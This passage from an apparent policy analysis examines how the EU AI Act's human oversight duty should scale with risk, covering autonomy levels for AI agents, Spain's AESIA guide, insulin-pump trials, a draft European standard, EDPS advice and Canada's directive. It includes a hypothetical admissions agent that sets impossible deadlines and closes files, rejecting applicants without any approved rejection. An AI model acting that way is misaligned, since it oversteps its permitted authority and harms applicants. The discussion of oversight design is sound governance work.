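The provider should also learn from what happens after the sale. Baum and Laux place the deployer's cycle of planning, use and inspection within the longer period in which the provider remains responsible for the system. If several schools report that teachers are overloaded, the provider can lower the limit for all of them.

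### Who has to act after a change?

Griesel and Matschak argue that both providers and deployers should regularly reassess whether their oversight is proportionate. The Act's strongest trigger for this is a "substantial modification", which requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. A change made after sale is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

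*Update Opacity* (2026) gives the move from decision support to automated decisions as an example of a changed purpose. If the exam board removed the examiners' review on its own initiative, it could become the provider under Article 25 and would then have to identify suitable oversight measures itself. If the provider had planned for both modes, the switch would be ordinary use, but the instructions should contain an oversight plan for each.

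Many changes in context leave the software as it was, so they don't fit this definition well.

| What changes | Example | Who has to respond |
|---|---|---|
| The software | An unplanned update makes the marks harder to interpret | The provider, with a new assessment if the update affects compliance |
| The software's role | The exam board lets marks take effect without review | The board, which may become the provider |
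| The volume | The number of candidates doubles | The board monitors the system, reports problems and updates its rights assessment, and the provider reviews the risks |
| The staff | Experienced examiners leave | The board, which must assign competent people |

The Act is less clear about what happens if the exam board buys the version meant for homework and uses it unchanged for the entrance exam. Article 25's rule on changing a system's purpose covers only systems that become high-risk as a result, and the homework version was already high-risk. *Update Opacity* counts a new context that changes the system's purpose as a substantial modification, though the board could object that it never changed the system. The paper's broader reading protects candidates better, because otherwise nobody may have planned oversight for the exam. Under either reading, the board would breach Article 26 by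 ignoring the instructions for use.

The Commission may settle some of this in its planned guidelines. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists separate documents on substantial modification, responsibilities along the supply chain, and the duties of providers and deployers. The Commission also plans a template for the rights assessment, which could usefully include a question on whether the provider's assumptions match the deployer's workload.

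### One agent at several levels

AI agents are harder to plan for because the same agent may do one task alone and need permission for the next. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes three ways to measure an agent's autonomy: by how well it performs tasks, by its role when working with a user, and by the user's role. The user's role is the most helpful measure for Article 14 because it describes what people still do.

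*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels as follows. The right-hand column applies them to a hypothetical agent in a university admissions office, another high-risk use.

| Level | User's role | In the admissions office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | An officer plans the work, and the agent helps when she asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share the work, and she can take over the agent's part |
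| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for her views, and she can request changes but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts her only when it is stuck or needs approval for an important action |
| 5 | Observer | The agent decides everything, and she can only read its logs or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from an agent's abilities. They show how one agent with the same model and tools could work at all five levels. A provider therefore can't determine the level from the model's capabilities alone. Feng and colleagues consider level 1 well suited to high-stakes expert work, and level 4 to tasks with many low-stakes decisions.

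The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts these levels and calls for more rigorous controls at the higher ones. That is reasonable as a general rule, but a higher level doesn't always mean that people are less protected. A level 4 agent that needs approval for every rejection may protect applicants better than a level 3 agent that asks about selection criteria and later rejects people by itself.

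The "user" in this scheme can be another AI agent, but Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons. A level 2 agent whose collaborator is another agent might have no human oversight. At level 5, the observer can only switch the agent off, so someone else would need the power to reverse individual rejections.

Feng and colleagues propose testing an agent's level by first letting it work alone. If it reaches a set pass mark, it is at level 5. If not, the testers add more human involvement each round until it passes. This measures how much help the agent needs to do well, which can differ from how much freedom it has. An agent that rejects applicants without asking anyone would still fall short of level 5 if it did so badly. An authority should therefore also look at what the agent has permission to do.

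### Can one level be right for the whole agent?

A single level fixed before sale will rarely suit every task. Suppose the admissions agent sends 15,000 requests for missing documents and proposes 12,000 rejections. If an officer has to approve every action, approving the document requests alone takes 250 hours at a minute each. She could instead use that time to give each of the 1,500 most doubtful rejections ten more minutes. If the agent does every task at level 5, applicants get their document requests quickly, but wrongful rejections also go out quickly.

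The provider could instead set a maximum level for each task. The agent might request documents at level 4, help rank applicants at level 2, and never send a rejection without an officer's approval. The university could choose lower levels, for instance in its first year with the agent. Setting levels by task fits the commensurate clause better than using one level for everything, because oversight can match the risk of each task.

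Feng and colleagues similarly propose autonomy certificates. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy allowed for an agent, given its technical specifications and environment. A new tool or a different environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it. The Act has no such certificates, but a provider could still list the changes after which the university must review its settings.

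Limits on individual tasks can still fail to prevent harm that comes from several tasks combined. Suppose the agent may set deadlines and close incomplete files, but may not reject anyone. It gives an applicant two days to send a certificate that her old school needs a week to issue, and then closes her file. She loses her chance of a place, although nobody approved a rejection. The university should define the agent's permissions by their effect on applicants, and treat closing a file as a rejection.

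In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) try to deal with harms that build up over many small actions. They argue that approving every action defeats the purpose of an agent, while reviewing overall patterns can be too coarse and too late. Their main example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence and declines low-priority requests. Each refusal may look harmless, but together they can leave a student without supervision.

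Their answer is a written agenda of rules, values and conditions for handing a matter to a human. A person revises the agenda after reading what the agent did. This is a fuller version of the anticipatory mode that Baum and Laux describe. An admissions officer who read a sample of closed files might notice the two-day deadlines and add a rule against them. The new rule would not help applicants who had already missed their deadline unless she also reopened their files.

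### Who sets the limits for an agent?

Baum and colleagues suggest that Article 26 could make the deployer responsible for writing the agenda, while Article 14 would require the provider to build an agent that can follow it. This division makes sense because the university knows its applicants and the provider knows the software. The provider could also supply a default agenda for universities that have never written one.

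They leave open whether a deployer that writes its own agenda could become a provider under Article 25. It would be strange if a university took on the provider's duties merely by making an agent more cautious. Choosing among settings the provider planned for is probably ordinary use. Letting the agent send rejections that the provider had reserved for people would look much more like a new purpose.

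Their account deals with one person who supervises one or more agents, and they say it would need further work where several people share oversight or the deployer is an institution. This is an important limit for the Act, because most deployers of high-risk systems are institutions. If six admissions officers can all edit the agenda, the university also has to decide who may relax a rule and who checks the result.

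Baum and colleagues also think current agents probably do not meet the conditions for this kind of oversight, which include being able to follow reasons as well as flat rules. They conclude that if a high-risk agent can't support this kind of oversight, and effective oversight requires it, deployment should wait. A provider could avoid that delay by restricting the agent to tasks that people can oversee in other ways, such as requesting documents.

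For general-purpose agents, it may be unclear who the provider of the high-risk system is. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) advises providers to ask what deployers will use their agent for and which uses are reasonably foreseeable. A company that sells a general office agent must therefore either plan oversight for uses such as admissions or clearly exclude them, as many presumably will.

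A university might still set up such an agent to sift applications. *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), from the legal blog Data Protection Report, lists creating an agent for a high-risk purpose among the ways an organisation can become a provider. The university would then have to identify the oversight measures as well as carry them out. Unlike most providers, it would know the setting where the agent is used, but it might know little about how the underlying model fails or when the seller will replace it. It should at least arrange to hear about model updates in advance and rerun its own tests before the updated agent handles real applications.

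## How have authorities and standards bodies applied the clause?

No authority has turned the commensurate clause into a binding scale, and the existing guidance conflicts. Spain's AI supervisory agency usually recommends that a person approve every action of a high-risk system. The draft European standard on human oversight allows for reviewing decisions afterwards, which the Spanish agency discourages. Canada has a fixed scale for its federal government, which gives a good idea of what the EU would gain and lose by adopting one.

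### Spain's preference for approval

The Spanish agency, AESIA, developed its guide in a pilot sandbox, a programme in which companies work through the Act's requirements with officials. The guide is not legally binding. The version of 10 December 2025 predates the Digital Omnibus amendments, and AESIA planned to update it once the legislators had approved them.

Where AESIA explains paragraph 3, it only divides the work between provider and deployer and doesn't discuss the word "commensurate". Its answer to the question of how much oversight is enough comes later, when it describes three "levels of autonomy" that the designers of a system can choose from:

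- Human-in-command is the level AESIA wants for every system.
- Human-in-the-loop is the level it usually recommends for high-risk uses, even when a person has to approve a lot of actions.
- Human-on-the-loop here means review after the system has acted. AESIA does not particularly recommend this for high-risk uses, because harm to fundamental rights can be hard to reverse.

At every level, people must be able to switch the system off immediately. The system must also record what it proposed and what the person finally did. An authority could use these records to find an official who had changed only three of 4,000 proposals and ask how carefully she had read them.

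AESIA's concern about irreversible harm is sound, and human approval fits one of its two main examples well. In that example, families apply for public aid, software proposes an amount, and an official reviews each application. Nobody needs an answer within seconds, and a family that wrongly gets nothing may fall behind on the rent before anyone corrects the mistake.

As a general method, though, the guide has several weaknesses. It treats autonomy as a result of the form of oversight chosen, so autonomy can't help determine that choice. It has no level for a person who can stop an action during a short delay, or for limits that people set in advance. AESIA also leaves the choice of level to the deployer, whereas Article 14(3) requires the provider to identify the measures before sale. Finally, AESIA repeats the EU expert group's view that human intervention in every decision is often neither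 possible nor desirable, which is hard to reconcile with recommending it for most high-risk uses.

### A doctor for every dose of insulin?

AESIA's other main example is a smart insulin pump for people with a chronic disease. The system measures the patient's blood values and proposes the next dose. A doctor validates or adjusts the dose before the patient fills the pump and takes the insulin. AESIA requires this approval because a wrong dose could harm the patient immediately.

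In real automated insulin-delivery devices, by contrast, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, and software adjusts the pump without human approval. The table shows how decisions are divided in Control-IQ, a widely used system.

| Decision | Who makes it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Raise or lower the background insulin | The software | Every five minutes |
| Give an extra dose for high glucose | The software | At most once an hour |
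| Give insulin for a meal | The patient | At each meal |
| Choose the settings the software works from | The doctor and patient | At the start and at check-ups |
| Turn the automation off | The patient | At any time |

Brown and colleagues (2019) tested this system in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. Of 168 patients, 112 used the automated system and 56 used a pump and sensor without automatic adjustment. The share of time that patients' glucose stayed in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with automation and remained at 59% without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Patients using the automated system also spent slightly less time with low glucose. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose, but one patient in the automated group developed ketoacidosis,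 a dangerous condition caused by a lack of insulin, after part of the pump failed.

A device with even more autonomy also improved glucose control. *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell et al., 2022) tested a pump that starts from the patient's body weight and calculates every dose itself. The patient enters only the approximate size of each meal. After 13 weeks, average HbA1c, a measure of long-term glucose, had fallen from 7.9% to 7.3% with the device and stayed at 7.7% under standard care. Severe episodes of low glucose were more frequent with the device (17.7 per 100 patient-years, compared with 10.8 under standard care), but the difference could be due to chance.

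Neither trial compared the software with a doctor who approved each dose, so they can't show how much such approval would add. Approving each dose would be impossible in practice, because the software in the first trial can change the insulin dose 288 times a day. A doctor with 100 patients would have 28,800 changes to review each day, which would take 80 hours at ten seconds each. If she approved doses only three times a day, the pump could not respond to a walk or a late lunch.

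The doctor's approval might not catch the fault that worries AESIA either. AESIA asks in its guide what would happen if a broken device misread the patient's blood and proposed the wrong dose. But in the example, the doctor checks the dose against blood values that the same system collected, so a plausible wrong reading would mislead her too. A patient who feels unwell and pricks a finger for a separate measurement is much more likely to discover the fault.

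A doctor can contribute more by reviewing the pump's settings. Nimri and colleagues (2020) ran a trial with 108 young people in which either physicians or software revised the insulin settings every three weeks. Glucose was in the target range about 52% of the time with the physicians and 50% with the software, so the software met the trial's standard for "not worse". With three weeks between revisions, a doctor has time to examine each proposed change and ask the patient about it. AESIA's example would make more sense for a device whose doses change every few weeks.

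The comparison shows that severe possible harm and high autonomy do not by themselves justify having a person approve every decision. An insulin pump has both, yet tested software, dose limits, alarms and regular reviews probably protect patients better than approval of each dose would. This result doesn't transfer easily to AESIA's aid example, because aid software gets no signal when it wrongly refuses a family, whereas the pump gets a new glucose reading within five minutes and can correct a slightly wrong dose.

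European medical-device law, like Article 9 of the AI Act, puts safe design first, protective measures such as alarms second, and information for users last. A maximum dose built into an insulin pump therefore takes priority over an instruction to watch for large doses. Not every insulin algorithm will count as AI under the Act, but a manufacturer whose algorithm does will have to meet both sets of rules.

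The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, explained how the AI Act and EU medical device law fit together in MDCG 2025-6, a non-binding joint paper of June 2025. The paper treats human oversight as something to combine with existing work on risk and usability, but it does not set levels of oversight for different devices. The manufacturer still has to decide whether a doctor should review doses, settings or only alarms.

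### The draft European standard

A harmonised standard will probably matter more to most providers than any national guide. Following the standard is voluntary, but once the EU has cited it in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system that conforms to it meets the requirements it covers.

The draft standard prEN 18229-1 originally covered human oversight, logging and transparency. The European Trade Union Confederation reported in its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) that the working group had sent its final version to the Commission in January. The standards bodies then split the draft. Part 1 now covers only logging, according to iTeh's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in a standards catalogue. Human oversight has moved to Part 3, prEN 18229-3. AESIA's guide still uses the old title, so a company that follows the reference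 will get the wrong document.

Germany's standards institute published the English draft of Part 3 on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) records. DIN's table of contents lists three categories of oversight measure:

- retrospective review;
- intervention triggered by an alert;
- continuous monitoring.

These categories differ in what prompts a person to act. None of the headings includes a level of autonomy, and approval of every output is not a separate category. The draft covers remote biometric identification separately and includes technical ways to prevent the release of matches that nobody has reviewed. This is close to the Act, which requires approval before action only for those systems.

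The draft places the choice of measures within risk management. Its headings run from identifying risk scenarios to setting a "reaction timeframe" and then selecting and documenting the measures. The time available to react is a practical basis for scaling oversight. An alarm may give a patient enough time to act if a fault in an insulin pump becomes dangerous after 40 minutes, but a surgical robot needs a built-in limit if a fault becomes dangerous in half a second, because an alarm would come too late. The draft has a separate heading for cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, so the drafters evidently expect some high-risk systems to act too fast for people to intervene.

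Another heading covers limits on residual risk when the provider relies on measures that the deployer carries out. If strict enough, such limits could prevent a provider from selling aid software with a serious known fault and just telling officials to watch for it. The draft also covers overload and tests for automation bias, which matter if an official has 300 applications to check in a day.

The final standard could conflict with AESIA's guide if it follows the draft. For example, a provider might review small aid payments after they are made and meet every condition the standard sets for retrospective review. AESIA's guide would discourage this, but the provider could rely on the presumption of conformity, which a non-binding guide can't remove. An authority could still try to rebut the presumption with evidence that the arrangement fails to protect families.

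### Will the standard be ready in time?

The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. By 21 October 2026, they had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, under an exceptional procedure, an AI standard can skip its final vote if the public enquiry has a positive result. The standards bodies then address the comments in the next version. This saves time, but a weakness that commenters find in the human oversight draft could remain in the first edition.

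A draft can also fail at the enquiry stage. The quality management draft did not get enough votes in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, ETUC reported, and it was not published until October. If Part 3 took as long after its own enquiry, it would be published around the middle of 2027. Providers would then have about half a year before the duties for Annex III systems apply on 2 December 2027, and the presumption of conformity would still depend on the standard being cited in the Official Journal.

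The people whom oversight should protect can't easily follow this work. ETUC notes that ongoing projects are confidential, and DIN sells the human oversight draft for at least €105.20. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request is particularly relevant to human oversight because the choice between prior approval and later review affects people's rights as well as the engineering.

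An international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, is also being drafted. The Serbian standards institute's entry for the draft, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (ISS, 2025), describes it as guidance on human control and monitoring for all types of organisations. The draft extends ISO/IEC TS 8200, a specification on keeping automated AI systems controllable, and was out for ballot until 19 February 2026. It could help a provider organise its oversight, but it contains no requirements, and following it would not give a presumption of conformity with Article 14.

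### What the Commission has said so far

The Commission has not yet issued guidelines on how much human oversight the Act requires. Its draft guidelines on high-risk classification were open for comment until 23 June 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. These guidelines will not be binding, and the Commission states in the draft that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

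In one passage that bears on the commensurate clause, the Commission writes that a system's intended purpose matters for assessing compliance with the high-risk requirements as well as for classification, and that a provider should describe the different contexts it has in mind. A provider that sells the same aid software for school-trip grants and emergency housing should therefore name both uses. It would then be hard to defend a single oversight plan that considered only the grants.

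### When a recommendation works like a decision

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, and under the AI Act it will also supervise their AI systems. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the most practical advice of these documents but offers no legal interpretation. The EDPS rejects a single model and says oversight should fit the context, the task and the risks.

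Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS suggests that the deployer presume the decision is automated and treat the system as if it were acting autonomously. A system that formally only gives advice can therefore need the same oversight as one that makes decisions.

The EDPS gives the example of an algorithm that Poland's employment offices used from 2014 to 2019 to decide how much support jobseekers should get. Advisers were formally allowed to override its classifications, but they had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. AESIA's categories would class this system as human-in-the-loop, the recommended level, although the advisers could do very little to protect jobseekers.

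An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations 95% of the time. This figure alone doesn't show whether the officers disagreed when the system was wrong, and the same is true of the 97% approval rate among Claude Code users.

AESIA and the EDPS both suggest using planted errors to test human oversight. AESIA wants a "forced error" mode in which the system deliberately gives wrong outputs to test whether people trust it too much. It allows this only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could cause a real one. The EDPS describes a live version from X-ray screening, in which software inserts fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they found them. The difference makes sense because a fictional threat in X-ray screening may cause a short delay, while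 a deliberately wrong insulin dose could reach a patient.

The EDPS accepts reviewing only a sample of decisions where there are too many to check each one in real time, but warns that harm may already have happened by the time a decision is reviewed and that errors outside the sample can go unnoticed. It recommends checking a larger share of high-risk and low-confidence cases and making sure the sample includes different groups. For example, an aid office might review 2% of ordinary payments, 30% of the cases where the software is unsure, and enough applications from each district to notice if one gets unusually many refusals.

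The EDPS also cites experiments by the Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair system than from an unfair one, and they tended to put their employer's interests first. This result is a problem for the argument that approval by default protects people from discrimination. A loan officer who has to approve each refusal may still pass on the system's bias, especially if her manager wants fewer risky loans.

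### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making uses a fixed scale. It binds most federal departments when they use automated systems in administrative decisions, but not private companies. Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score places the system at one of four levels.

| Level | Score | Expected impact | Who may decide |
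|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | The system alone |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | A human makes the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and permanent | A human makes the final decision |

Other duties, such as outside review, also become stricter at higher levels, but the four levels set only one threshold for human involvement, between 50% and 51%. Singapore's grid, by comparison, doesn't assign a fixed form of oversight to each result.

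Canada's threshold is based on mostly the same reasoning as AESIA's guide, that a human should make the decision when harm would be serious and hard to reverse. But AESIA usually recommends human approval throughout the high-risk tier, while Canada requires it only above a certain score. A Canadian department can also calculate its system's score and show an auditor whether it is above the threshold.

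Other safeguards can also reduce the human oversight required. A department earns points for measures such as consultation, data quality checks and ways to challenge a decision. If it earns at least 80% of the points available, the directive's scoring rules deduct 15% from the system's risk score. For example, a benefits system that starts at 54% needs an official to make every final decision. With enough safeguards, its score falls below 50%, and it may make final decisions without an official.

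This scoring applies the trade-off reading of autonomy numerically. It gives departments a strong reason to improve their safeguards, which may help more people than an official's hurried approval would. But a department could earn points for safeguards that don't catch the mistakes an official would have caught. For example, it could earn them for good data and thorough consultation even if only a caseworker would notice that a claimant had misunderstood a question. Article 14 doesn't allow safeguards to replace human oversight this completely, because it always requires effective oversight.

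The questionnaire also asks whether a system automates a decision fully or only partly, so autonomy affects the score, but it is one of many answers and can't determine the score alone. For example, a fully automatic system for renewing library cards would stay at a low level.

### Certainty or fit?

A fixed scale makes obligations easier to predict. A small provider would know before designing its software whether it had to include an approval step, and could budget for one. Two authorities would be less likely to judge the same product differently. A refused applicant could also benefit, because proving that nobody reviewed her case is much easier than proving that the review was not commensurate with the risk.

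The main drawback of a scale is that it has to leave out most of the differences between systems. If the EU applied Canada's threshold to medical devices, an insulin pump would probably require a human decision, because a serious overdose can kill. The manufacturer would have to slow the pump down so that a doctor could approve each dose, and many patients would be worse off. Canada avoids this problem because its directive covers only administrative decisions, which are more alike than the uses in the Act's high-risk tier.

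A scale can also encourage people to aim for a favourable score. A department at 51% has a strong reason to look for one more safeguard point, while a department at 74% has little to gain from one, even if its claimants need the protection more. Compliance with a rule that "a human makes the final decision" is easy to check from signatures, but they don't show whether the official had time to read the file.

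Checklists raise similar problems. Langer and colleagues accept that checklists could make compliance straightforward, but warn that they may not reduce risk effectively, which is the purpose of the Act. They also doubt that a checklist could be complete, since it could always include more detail about overseers' skills or the length of their shifts. It is also unclear how often a provider should repeat the checklist.

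A compromise would be to set a default for each kind of use and let providers depart from it if they have evidence. For welfare decisions, the default might be human approval of every refusal. A provider that wanted to replace this with later review would have to show that reviewers caught at least as many planted errors, and that they reopened wrong refusals before families missed a rent payment. For insulin pumps, the default could be limits, alarms and regular review of the settings. Small providers without the money for such tests could follow the default, but their customers might pay for approvals that a larger competitor had shown to be unnecessary.
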